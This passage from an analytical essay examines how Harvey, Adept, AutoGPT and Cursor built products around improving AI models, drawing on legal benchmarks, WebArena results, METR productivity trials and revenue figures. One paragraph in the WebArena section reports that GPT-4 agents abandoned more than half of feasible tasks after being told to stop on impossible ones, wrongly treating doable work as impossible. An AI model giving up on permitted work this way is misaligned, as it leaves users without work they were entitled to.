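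The two tests conflict less than they seem to. Harvey's agent tasks average about 50 criteria. An agent that met each criterion 97% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 50 only about 22% of the time. It would score very well on a test with partial credit, but a lawyer would still have to correct its work nearly four times in five.

### The Vals reports

When Harvey released BigLaw Bench, the analyst Neil Cameron told Legal IT Insider that law firms badly needed a non-partisan test (*The Gen AI LLM benchmarking war starts here*). The closest thing to one came from Vals AI, an evaluation company, in February 2025. It compared Harvey, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI and Vecflow's Oliver with a control group of lawyers on seven tasks: extracting data, answering questions about documents, summarising them, marking up contracts, analysing transcripts, writing chronologies,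 and researching company filings in EDGAR, a US government database.

Harvey entered six of the tasks and had the best score on five, including 94.8% for questions about documents, according to LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). It beat the lawyers on four tasks and matched them on chronologies, and the lawyers did better on the sixth. CoCounsel scored between 73.2% and 89.6% on its four tasks, as Thomson Reuters reports in *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*. These figures probably make the products look somewhat better than they are, because each company chose which tasks to enter, and LexisNexis withdrew its product from this part of the study after Vals had written the report.

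The second report, published in October 2025, is more awkward for companies like Harvey, though Harvey did not take part. Vals tested three specialised research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ordinary ChatGPT on 200 questions about American law, using a method described in Vals AI's *Industry Reports*. All four did better than the lawyers and finished within four points of each other, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). A specialised product can still be worth buying for its permissions or its links to a firm's files, but its maker can't easily sell it on accuracy if ChatGPT is about as accurate.

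### Following GPT-5.4 into Harvey

On 5 March 2026 Harvey announced GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's latest model, and made it available to customers the same day. Harvey had tested the model through early access and found that it scored 1.2 points higher than GPT-5.2 on BigLaw Bench. Firms that already have contracts with Harvey and have stored their documents there can therefore get a new model almost immediately.

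Harvey's release of GPT-5 went less smoothly. Artificial Lawyer's *GPT-5 Tops Harvey’s BigLaw Bench Eval* (2025), published on 8 August, covered Harvey's test results and plans for the model. More than three months later, a Harvey help page updated on 21 November listed GPT-5 only in automatic mode, for some Assistant tasks, in the United States and the European Union.

The public record shows only that GPT-5.4 was available in Harvey. Harvey has not published the share of requests that went to the model, or whether lawyers gave it harder work or finished sooner. Some lawyers may not have had access to it, since administrators decide which models their firm can use. Five days after the launch, Grupen praised GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in an article on Harvey's choice of models, but did not mention GPT-5.4. This is weak evidence that even Harvey's own staff needed time to learn what the new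 model was good for.

Across the legal profession, regular use of AI appears to lag well behind what models can do. Contrary Research estimates that models available in early 2026 could handle roughly 80% of legal tasks, but that only 15% of lawyers were actively using AI in their daily work. A survey of 1,300 legal professionals found that 69% used general-purpose AI for work, up from 31% in 2025, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *OpenAI Hires Ironclad Co-Founder Jason Boehmig as Tech Giant Moves Into Legaltech*, a secondhand and rather promotional account. Both figures could be right, because many people who use AI for work do not use it every day. Firms that save time with AI may also have less to bill, since about 90% of legal revenue comes from hourly billing.

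### The laboratories start selling to lawyers

Harvey's sales have grown very fast, regardless of how lawyers use the product. Sacra estimated its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, at $50 million in December 2024. By September 2026 it had passed $400 million, with more than 3,000 customers, according to a post by Weinberg cited in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026). Harvey counts 80% of the Am Law 100, a ranking of the largest American law firms, among its users, but that figure includes any firm that has bought seats, whether ten or a thousand.

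Meanwhile, Harvey's suppliers have become its competitors. On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released a legal plugin, a package of instructions and ready-made procedures, for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The plugin reviewed contracts against a company's own rules, suggested changes to the wording, sorted nondisclosure agreements and ran privacy checks, according to Allens' *AI and the legal profession* (2026), which called it a starter kit. Even so, shares in Thomson Reuters fell more than 17% in Toronto the following Tuesday (Marchese, *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*), and shares in the owner of LexisNexis fell 14% (Goodman, *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*).

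Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Makes Next AI Push with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp* (2026) reported that Harvey became Anthropic's partner less than four weeks later. In May, Anthropic released 12 more legal plugins and over 20 connectors, which let Claude use other companies' software. Setup for each plugin begins with questions about the legal team's rules, risk tolerance and house style. ComplexDiscovery's *Claude for Legal Arrives and the Legal AI Stack Gets Re-Segmented Overnight* argues that this setup takes over the customising that legal AI companies had built their businesses on.

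OpenAI, an early investor in Harvey, has followed. It planned a product called Codex for Legal, according to Artificial Lawyer's *OpenAI Plans 'Codex For Legal'* (2026), and hired Jason Boehmig, a co-founder of the contract software company Ironclad, to run a legal business (Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder*). Claude Code has likewise put coding startups in competition with Anthropic, whose models they buy.

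### Does distribution protect Harvey?

The case for Harvey starts with how law firms buy software. A partner who chooses a well-known product that other large firms have already approved takes little personal risk. "Nobody gets fired for buying Harvey", said Marc Andrusko of the venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in the company. Harvey can also offer models from competing laboratories and move work to another supplier when one has an outage. In Fortune (2026), a writer from Thomson Reuters made the related argument that the system around the model matters more than the model's intelligence. Thomson Reuters sells such a system, but it is right that a clever model is of little use to a firm that can't safely give it the files.

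Harvey's figures since January support this side. Its valuation rose from $11 billion in March to $15.5 billion in September, and its revenue kept growing after Anthropic's plugins came out. But eight months is a short test, because firms already under contract could not all leave at once.

The opposing argument is that Harvey has less to add as general models improve. A partner at Quinn Emanuel, a large litigation firm, built a platform for the firm directly on Claude with almost no background in coding. Freshfields is developing its own legal agents with Anthropic. Firms that buy specialised products may not stay with one. Asplund reports in *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world* that some have contracts with both Harvey and its Swedish rival Legora and move seats between them from project to project. This suggests that the documents and habits lawyers build up in one product do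 little to keep them there. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) argues that the AI laboratories will end up collecting rent from both companies.

Microsoft's experience suggests that distribution alone is not enough. Lawyers already spend their days in Word, and no legal startup comes close to Microsoft's reach. Yet Microsoft's Legal Agent was not good enough to make a real impact by June 2026, according to market feedback in Artificial Lawyer's *OpenAI Targets the Legal Vertical* (2026). Distribution seems to protect a company while its product is about as good as the alternatives. Harvey can keep its product that good by buying the best models, provided the laboratories keep selling them on terms similar to those for their own products.

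Roberts and Wilkins say they don't know whether companies like Harvey can last. So far Harvey has been better at keeping its customers than its technical lead. Its partnership with Anthropic may be a greater risk. One of the connectors Anthropic released in May lets lawyers query Harvey and analyse their Vault projects from inside Claude. A lawyer who works this way still needs Harvey for the documents and permissions, but gets used to opening Claude, which would make Harvey easier to replace later.

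## Adept and AutoGPT: agents that the models of 2022 and 2023 could not run

Unlike Casetext and Harvey, which built on a model that could already do useful legal work, Adept and AutoGPT started without a model good enough for what they were meant to do. Adept, a San Francisco startup founded in 2022, set out to train a model that could operate any ordinary software. AutoGPT, a free program released on 30 March 2023, ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it could pursue a goal with little human help. Both attracted enormous interest but did not work as planned.

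### What Adept showed in 2022

Adept's chief executive, David Luan, had run research and engineering at OpenAI and then led Google's work on large language models. Adept's *ACT-1* (2022), posted on 14 September, introduced the company's first model with a set of short videos. A Chrome extension gave ACT-1 a custom rendering of the visible part of a web page, and the model chose an action, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. It then observed the result and chose again. In one video, the model completed a task in Salesforce, a program for tracking customers, from a single typed sentence. The task might normally take more than ten clicks. In other videos, the model worked in a spreadsheet, moved between programs and looked up facts it lacked.

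Adept acknowledged that it had sped up the videos, and it published no success rate with them. A video like this shows that a model finished a task once, but not how many attempts failed first, which is most of what a customer needs to know for a job of ten or more steps. Adept still predicted that within a few years people would mostly tell computers what to do in ordinary language.

Investors put $65 million into Adept in early 2022 and another $350 million a year later, according to Adept (2023). They included Microsoft and the venture arms of Atlassian and Workday, three companies that make the kind of office software Adept's agent was supposed to operate. Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024) put Adept's valuation at more than $1 billion. By coincidence, Adept announced the second round on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4.

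### From one sentence to a list of clicks

Adept's product was much narrower than its demonstration. In November 2023, the company began letting the public try a tool called Workflows, which ran on a newer model, ACT-2 (Adept, 2023). A user taught it a job as a series of actions like "click" and "type", then watched it carry them out. One such job was to open invoices attached to emails and enter the totals in accounting software. In effect, this left most of the planning to the user. Adept expected that users would later be able to give more general instructions, like those it had shown ACT-1 following a year earlier.

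Adept had also dropped the custom rendering of web pages in ACT-1's scaffold after at most 14 months, because ACT-2 read the pixels on the screen directly.

Workflows seems to have been useful within its limits. Adept reported more than 95% reliability for business customers that set up their workflows with its help, but warned other users that they would often need to word their instructions carefully. By June 2024, some customers were using the product for critical work, in workflows of up to dozens of steps, according to the company statement in MediaPost's *Amazon Hires Founders From Enterprise AI Startup To Support 'AGI' Team*. But the product would spread slowly if Adept had to help set up each customer's workflows.

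### Why Adept changed its plan

On 28 June 2024 Adept announced that Luan and four other co-founders were leaving for Amazon. Amazon also took a non-exclusive licence to Adept's agent technology, models and a few datasets. GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept* reported that Adept had about 100 employees before the deal, and that Amazon said around 20 would stay.

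Adept explained that pursuing both general intelligence and a business product "would've required spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models". Luan gave a fuller account the following year in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* (Heath, 2025). He thought that a company without the largest computers had to give up on building the smartest models, and that each of the main remaining research problems would need a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. Even a $10 billion cluster would have cost 24 times what Adept had raised. Luan was by then an Amazon executive and had reason to defend the deal, but his account is consistent with what Adept said at the time.

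He also told Heath that he did not want to help customers run agents on top of another company's model. Adept could have followed Casetext and Harvey by keeping its customers and web software and buying better models as they came out. Its history is therefore good evidence that a startup will struggle to pay for a leading model of its own, but much weaker evidence against building a product and waiting for another company's model.

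### AutoGPT's loop

Toran Bruce Richards, who publishes as Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT 16 days after GPT-4 became public. He trained nothing. AutoGPT was only a scaffold, and anybody with access to OpenAI's API could run it. Its basic design is clear from the features listed in Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, a reading of the code by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, and the description in New Atlas' *The insane promise*:

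1. The user writes one or more goals. AutoGPT puts them in a prompt, along with the commands that the model may use, such as searching the web, opening a page or writing a file.
2. GPT-4 replies with its thoughts on the task, its reasons, an updated plan, criticism of its own work, and the command it proposes to run next.
3. The user approves the command, unless they have switched approval off.
4. AutoGPT runs the command and stores the result in its message history, its longer-term memory or a file. The cheaper GPT-3.5 summarises long texts.
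5. AutoGPT sends the goals and stored material back to GPT-4, which proposes another command.

A recipe test in Thought Eddies' blog post *Auto-GPT* shows how this could go wrong. The user asked AutoGPT to find a simple, healthy recipe and write it to a file. AutoGPT searched the web, opened a promising page on the Food Network site and tried to extract a recipe, but the command returned a message that the text contained no information on finding one. The user let the loop continue, and AutoGPT searched the same site several more times.

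Judging by its address, the page was probably a collection of recipe links, so a person would have clicked one. AutoGPT had reported the error to GPT-4, kept a record of it, and prompted it for self-criticism and a new plan, but GPT-4 still did not change its approach. The scaffold already had the parts needed to recover from a mistake, but the model could not use them well.

Analytics India Magazine reported that other users complained about AutoGPT getting stuck in loops, and Jina AI's *Auto-GPT Unmasked* listed looping and high cost among the reasons it was not ready for business use. Part of the cost comes from the design. If a program resends its whole history with every request, the model reads the result of the first step 19 times in a run of 20 steps. Summarising the history makes this cheaper, but the summary may leave out a detail needed in a later step.

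### How badly web agents did in 2023

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the problem on a larger scale in *WebArena*. They built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a shop management system, and filled them with data from real sites. They wrote 812 tasks, such as finding out when a customer last bought shampoo or posting a question to the right forum. A program checked the outcome of each task, so an agent could take any route that worked.

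Their best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks, averaging under two minutes per task. On a ten-step task, those rates would mean getting about 82% and 98% of single steps right. The researchers suspected that the models were bad at exploring and at recovering from failure, which fits the recipe run. GPT-3.5 in particular tended to repeat invalid actions.

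One line of the scaffold's instructions noticeably lowered GPT-4's score. Zhou and colleagues had included some impossible tasks, and at first they told the agents to stop if a task seemed impossible. GPT-4 then gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that were possible. Removing the instruction raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%, still 64 points below the students.

A company also could not easily have sold the agent for only the tasks it could do, because a customer who saw it do a job once had little reason to expect it to manage a slightly different one. The researchers made most tasks by filling in templates. For example, "fork metaseq" (copy one code project) and "fork all repos from Facebook" came from the same template. GPT-4 completed every version of the task for only four of the 61 templates in their analysis.

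The 2023 score of 14% is now only of historical interest, and it can't be compared with scores on WebArena-Lite, the checked set of 165 tasks that many researchers now use instead. *WebATLAS* (2025) justifies the change by arguing that many of the original tasks are impossible, since the students who tried them completed only 78%. That doesn't follow, because Zhou and colleagues traced half of the students' failures to misread questions and unfinished work, and the rest to their straying further from the task. The smaller, cleaner set may still be a better test.

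In August 2025 Luan told Heath that competing agents were about 60% reliable on average, while several businesses were getting more than 95% reliability from Nova Act, the browser agent his team had built at Amazon. By February 2026 Nova Act had reached the top of REALBench, a newer leaderboard for agents, according to a post by Luan quoted in CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*.

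Adept also reported 95% in 2023. Each figure comes from the company selling the agent and covers jobs that customers had set up for it. Reliability on chosen workflows can stay the same for two years while the range of jobs an agent can handle grows a great deal, so customers need to know both the reliability and the range.

### 178,000 stars

AutoGPT became one of the best-known projects on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. By September 2025 it had about 178,000 stars, according to Ecosyste.ms. Starring a project takes one click, and a star is closer to a bookmark than to a record of use.

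There is much less evidence of useful work. New Atlas found that many of the results people praised on Twitter were very basic. One kind of "whole website" was a contact form on a coloured background. Lifehacker Australia reported that the NVIDIA researcher Jim Fan called AutoGPT a "fun experiment" and warned against mistaking a prototype for a revolution. Richards hadn't oversold it either. In the project's list of limitations, Significant Gravitas warned that AutoGPT might do badly in real business settings and asked users to share their results if it did well.

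The stars do show that many people wanted an agent like this. Their interest may have helped later products find customers, much as ChatGPT led law firms to Casetext, but it didn't give AutoGPT contracts or daily users that it could keep until the models improved.

### What was ready when better models came

Anybody could have put a better model into the original AutoGPT, because its code remained free to download, but its makers chose to start again. Significant Gravitas' *AutoGPT Classic* describes the old program as a finished experiment with known security holes that nobody will fix, and sends users to a newer product, the AutoGPT Platform. By July 2026 the makers were comparing this platform with n8n and Zapier, tools in which a person sets up the steps that link one program to another. Like Adept, then, they moved towards letting the customer do some of the planning.

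The idea behind the loop has lasted much better than the code, since products built on OpenAI's API still use much the same cycle. But anybody can copy the loop, so inventing it gives little head start. The writer at Sequoia Capital spent one afternoon reading the code of several popular agents and found their core loops "pretty straightforward".

More of Adept's work carried over, but Amazon had to do far more than swap in a new model. Nova Act came out as a preview in March 2025, nine months after the deal, and as a full cloud service that December. When he left Amazon in February 2026, Luan wrote that his team had "scaled up the agent training recipes we invented at Adept" and done new research on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. He had described that research to Heath as building simulated versions of office software, where an agent sets itself a goal,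 tries to reach it and learns from the result.

Luan also claimed that Adept's technology and people now drive work on computer-using agents "at every major lab". The careers of Adept's founders give this only limited support. Four of the five who joined Amazon had left by the time Luan did, and GeekWire traced two of them to Meta and one to the data company Databricks.

### Counting the failures

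Casetext and Harvey are easy to study because they succeeded. Judging a strategy only by the companies that succeeded with it is called survivorship bias, and it makes building early look safer than it is. Suppose 20 startups each spend $3 million building for a future model, and the head start is worth $10 million to any that succeed. If four succeed, the 20 startups together have spent $60 million to gain $40 million. But someone who studied only those four would find each of them $7 million better off and conclude that building early pays.

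Adding Adept and AutoGPT to the count only partly corrects for survivorship bias, because both were famous. A startup that ran out of money before it launched anything leaves almost no record, so nobody knows how many companies built products for models that did not exist yet. Luck and patience also make it harder to separate the successes from the failures. The coding agent Devin had weak early results too, but it survived. To show that an early start helped, one would have to compare the successes with companies that waited for the better model before they started building.

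Estimates of how quickly a new capability reaches users can also leave out early work that proved useful elsewhere if they count only surviving companies. Adept lost its founders and most of its staff, but its training methods went into a product that Hertz and 1Password use.

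## Cursor: a code editor that gained from each new model

Cursor, a code editor, launched in March 2023, the same month as AutoGPT. It relied on the programmer to catch mistakes, whereas AutoGPT relied on GPT-4 to catch its own. According to the Chinese journalist Bao (鲍), in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, four students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had founded Cursor's maker, Anysphere, the year before. Early versions finished the code a programmer was typing and wrote new code on request in a chat window.

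A model can be wrong quite often and still be useful in this role. If a suggestion takes two seconds to read and a good one saves twelve, suggestions save time overall once more than one in six is good. So Anysphere could sell Cursor with the models of 2023 and give models larger pieces of work as they improved. By 2026 it was selling agents that plan and write whole features.

### The software around the model

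Cursor is a modified copy of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's widely used editor, so programmers could switch to it without giving up the tools they knew. Its maker, Anysphere, added parts that connect a model to a programmer's files.

One is an index of the codebase, meaning all the code in a project. The projects studied in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) average 1.1 million lines. Assuming ten tokens a line, that is 11 million tokens, far too many to send with every request. An index lets the editor find the passages relevant to a request. The editor then has to choose the context, which is everything the model will see. This includes those passages, perhaps an error message, and the project's standing instructions. Programmers can keep these instructions in a file called `.cursorrules`, stored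 with the code.

The model replies in text, which Cursor turns into changes at the right places in the right files. The programmer can accept the changes or go back to an earlier checkpoint. In agent mode, Cursor also runs commands. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agent can run the project's tests, read the errors and try again. AutoGPT used the same loop, but in Cursor the tests give the model a clear sign that something is wrong, and a programmer is usually there to stop it from repeating the same steps without progress.

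Cursor got these abilities in stages. Composer, a tool for editing several files at once, dates from mid-2024, according to He and colleagues. Cursor's agent features followed in November 2024, and the agent became the default in February 2025. In 2026 Cursor added a beta of Projects, in which a coordinator in the cloud plans the work and divides it among other agents, according to Amplifying's *Cursor*.

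### How soon a new model reaches users

Users could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and pay for them through Cursor or through their own accounts with those companies. Adding another model takes Cursor about as much work as replacing one.

On 14 August 2026, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX, a rocket company that also makes AI models, had completed its purchase of Anysphere, Cursor's developer. Cursor presented Grok 4.6, released two days earlier, as an early example of what the two companies could build together. A company that owns both the model and the editor can add a new model to the editor on release day without asking anyone for early access.

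Users may need longer to benefit. A programmer has to select the new model and learn which tasks it can now be trusted with, and colleagues still have to review the code. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over programmers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, which is three to five weeks at ten hours a week. Someone who already knows Cursor should adapt to a new model faster than a beginner adapts to Cursor, but none of the studies below compares the same users just before and just after a model swap, so it is hard to say how much faster.

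### Did better models cause the growth in revenue?

Cursor's annualised revenue grew from $1 million to $1 billion in two years, according to *Cursor Went From 1M to 1B Revenue in Two Years* (Walker, 2025). The figures in between come from weaker sources. Revenue passed $100 million in January 2025, according to Komo's directory page *What is Anysphere?*, and reached $500 million in June and $1 billion in November, according to *Anysphere*, a page of personal notes. *Cursor hits $2 billion in annual revenue as run rate doubles* (Çelebi, 2026) relays the $2 billion figure for early March from a Bloomberg source, and ABI Research gives a reported $4 billion for June 2026.

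| Date | Annualised revenue | Average monthly growth since the row above | What had changed in Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| About November 2023 | $1 million | – | Code completion and chat |
| January 2025 | $100 million | 39% | Editing of several files, then an agent |
| June 2025 | $500 million | 38% | Agent on by default |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | 15% | |
| Early March 2026 | $2 billion | 26% | Corporate buyers now 60% of revenue |
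| June 2026 | $4 billion | about 22% | Composer 2.5, a model of its own |

Bao's $2.7 billion, from around the same time as the last figure, may leave out individual subscribers, which could explain the difference. Stockopedia's *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals* reports, from company data, $2.6 billion of annualised revenue from businesses alone. If businesses still brought in 60% of the total, as in March, the total was about $4.3 billion.

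Cursor credits better models for much of what its users can now build. If a particular model had set off the boom, growth should have sped up after its release. Growth was almost the same before and after January 2025, at nearly 40% a month. This test is crude, because the first two figures are 14 months apart and could miss a surge between them. Growing by 38% a month is also much harder from $100 million than from $1 million, so something must have kept demand rising in early 2025.

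There are several possible causes. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the best models available to programmers in those months. Cursor also made its agent the default in February. Its low prices helped too. Bao reports that the company's gross margin was persistently negative, so it charged customers less than it cost to serve them. People also wanted AI coding tools in general. By February 2026, Anthropic's competitor to Cursor, Claude Code, had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion, about half a billion more than Cursor's.

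The best evidence that Cursor gained from new models is how heavily its users relied on Claude. An employee quoted by Bao said that Cursor's requests had once brought in 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. But an agent sends many more requests than a chat window does, so adding the agent would have raised that share even if the model had stayed the same.

Better models were probably necessary for the growth, because few people would go on paying for an agent that kept failing. We can't tell from the revenue figures which model mattered, or how much of the growth would have come anyway. To find out, Cursor would have to give a new model to a randomly chosen group of customers and not to the rest.

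### METR's first trial: slower with Cursor

Revenue also can't show whether customers work faster. Becker and colleagues at METR tested this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years.

The trial worked like this:

1. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI.
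2. The researchers then decided, in effect by tossing a coin, whether AI was allowed on each task.
3. When it was, the programmer could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
4. The programmer finished the task, made any changes a reviewer asked for, and reported the time spent.

The measure was the percentage change in completion time,

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

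adjusted for how hard the programmers expected each task to be. Across 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, S came to +19%. A job of 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it.

This result contradicted the forecasts. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, economists had forecast 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. Even after the study, the programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

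Screen recordings show that when programmers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the model's output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, so the model had no access to them.

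The trial probably doesn't show that Cursor makes programmers slower in general, because these programmers had the least to gain. They knew the code extremely well, and it was old, large and subject to strict review. In an earlier experiment, programmers using GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, were 56% faster, but they were writing a very basic web server from scratch. Becker and colleagues expected larger benefits in small new projects and unfamiliar code.

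Another explanation is inexperience, since only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* points out that the only one with more than 50 hours of practice worked 38% faster with AI. It also quotes Simon Willison's view that the trial mainly showed how long AI-assisted programming takes to learn. But one person is very little evidence, and Becker and colleagues found that programmers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the others.

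Many participants kept using Cursor anyway. Some told the researchers that working with AI took less effort, even when it took longer. If that is common, Cursor's revenue could rise quickly without its customers saving any time.

### METR's second trial and the people who wouldn't give up AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports on more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Those ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. Both estimates are very uncertain, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

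The method had also stopped working well. Programmers had to do about half their tasks, chosen at random, without AI, and more of them refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made things worse.

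For example, suppose a programmer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and does nothing for the rest. The true time saving is 25%. If the programmer leaves half the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial includes 25 of those and 50 of the others, and the measured saving falls to about 17%.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low and that AI was probably helping programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it called the data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found time savings of 5% to 25%, depending on the task and the programmer. Its author deliberately favoured high values to see how much selection could matter.

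Better models are a plausible cause of much of the change from 19% slower to 18% faster, but the trial can't separate their effect from other changes. The programmers had also gained practice, and many now used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, sometimes running several agents at once. Task times are also harder to report, because someone who does other work while an agent runs can't easily say how long the first task took.

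### What changed in projects that adopted Cursor

He and colleagues looked at whole projects instead of single tasks. They searched GitHub for projects containing Cursor's rules files and treated the date of the first such file as the date of adoption. They found 806 projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. Half had three contributors or fewer, so the projects were much smaller than those METR studied.

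Projects that take up a new tool may already be growing fast. The researchers therefore matched the adopters with 1,380 projects that had similar histories but no sign of Cursor, and used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among adopters) − (change among similar non-adopters).

If adopters went from 1,000 new lines a month to 1,500 while the others went from 1,000 to 1,200, the estimated effect would be 300 lines a month. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without Cursor, and their trends were similar before adoption.

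Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected in their first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Averaged over the whole period, lines added rose by about 29%, and the number of commits (saved sets of changes) did not rise significantly. Problems with the code lasted longer than the gain. Warnings from a program that checks code for likely faults rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%. Much of both increases probably comes from having more code. In a second statistical model that accounted for the size of the project, Cursor raised complexity by only 9%.

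He and colleagues found that complicated code slows later work, but not enough to explain why the gain disappeared. Complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel the benefit of Cursor. They suspect that many people tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped, which would account for part of the result. Projects where people kept updating the rules files did keep some of the extra speed.

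The study also measures Cursor's advantage over whatever programmers already used. Nearly half the projects that adopted Cursor showed signs of other AI tools, mostly GitHub Copilot. The researchers could not see which model a project used, so they could not tell whether later models gave longer-lasting gains.

Suproteem Sarkar, of the University of Chicago, studied companies and reached a much more favourable conclusion about Cursor's agent. LeadDev reports that organisations using it merged 39% more pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they join the main code. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo did not rise significantly. The full data cover tens of thousands of programmers, but the 39% comes from comparing 24 organisations with only eight others, so one unusual company could affect the result a lot. If one of the eight cut its output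 by 40% for unrelated reasons, the group's average would drop by five points and the agent would seem more effective than it was.

Sarkar also found that almost two in three first messages to the agent asked it to write code. Experienced programmers were more likely to ask for a plan first, and people who planned accepted more of the agent's work, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*. This pattern fits the idea that working with an agent is a skill that takes time to learn, though the people who plan may simply be better programmers.

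### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Who did the work | AI used | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 16 veterans of large projects | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | Time per task | 19% more |
| METR | 57 open-source programmers | Tools of late 2025, including Claude Code and Codex | Time per task | 18% less for returning programmers, 4% less for new ones |
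| He and colleagues | 806 mostly small projects | Cursor, model unknown | Lines added | 29% more, all of it early on |
| Sarkar | Programmers in companies | Cursor's agent | Merged pull requests | 39% more |

Suppose a programmer does 20 two-hour tasks in a 40-hour week. If each task takes 19% longer, the programmer finishes about 17. If output rises 39%, the programmer finishes about 28. One person could produce both results only by working on several tasks at once or by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests, and either is possible with an agent. More likely, the studies covered different people. Many of Sarkar's programmers knew their company's code less well than METR's volunteers knew their projects, and companies can require reviews and training that a volunteer project can't.

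The studies also measure output at different stages of software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a 2026 study of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, tracks the gains through to release. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of commits by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and the amount of software shipped by about 30%. People still have to decide what to build, review it and release it, and a better model does little to speed up those steps.

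More code can also create more work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data from 22,000 programmers in which individual gains continued, but time spent on reviews, bugs per programmer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster. In Cursor's published index, AI edits per programmer nearly tripled during 2026 and the typical pull request more than doubled in size. Cursor calls this evidence that programmers are shipping more. It is certainly evidence that they use Cursor more, but larger pull requests also take longer to check.

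Cursor got better models to programmers very quickly, but the measured benefit came later and was much smaller than the increase in code. Programmers at the companies paying Cursor hundreds of millions of dollars a year were already using the early-2025 models daily when METR found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with those models.

### Cursor's own models

Cursor's dependence on Anthropic became uncomfortable once Anthropic was selling Claude Code. Bao reports that Anthropic's executives had privately told Cursor's managers that Claude Code was more of a research project than a major business. Anthropic had also cut off another coding startup, Windsurf, from its models. On 5 January 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Truell, called an urgent all-staff meeting and said the company had to build its own models.

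Those models are called Composer, like the editing tool of 2024. Cursor built them on Kimi, the Chinese open-weight model that Harvey later used for Tenet. Cursor said that it had done more than 85% of the work on Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, and that Kimi made up only a small part of the final product. It is unclear what the 85% measures. If it is computing power, Cursor may well have used far more for further training than Moonshot used to train Kimi, but it still started from a model that could already write code. One of Cursor's engineers said that programmers liked Composer because it was fast and cheap, which matters to Cursor because it had been losing money on its customers' requests.

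Moonshot can't cut Cursor off from an open-weight model that Cursor has already downloaded, but it could decide not to publish the next one. Cursor would then have to keep improving an ageing base model or train a new one from scratch, which Adept had found too expensive.

Cursor soon reached a similar limit. In April 2026, it announced that it would train models on the Colossus computers of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX. "We've been bottlenecked by compute," it said in a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable. The agreement gave SpaceX the right to buy Anysphere for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion instead. SpaceX chose to buy in June, days after its stock market debut, and paid in shares. It wanted a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code and Codex, according to Fortune (2026).

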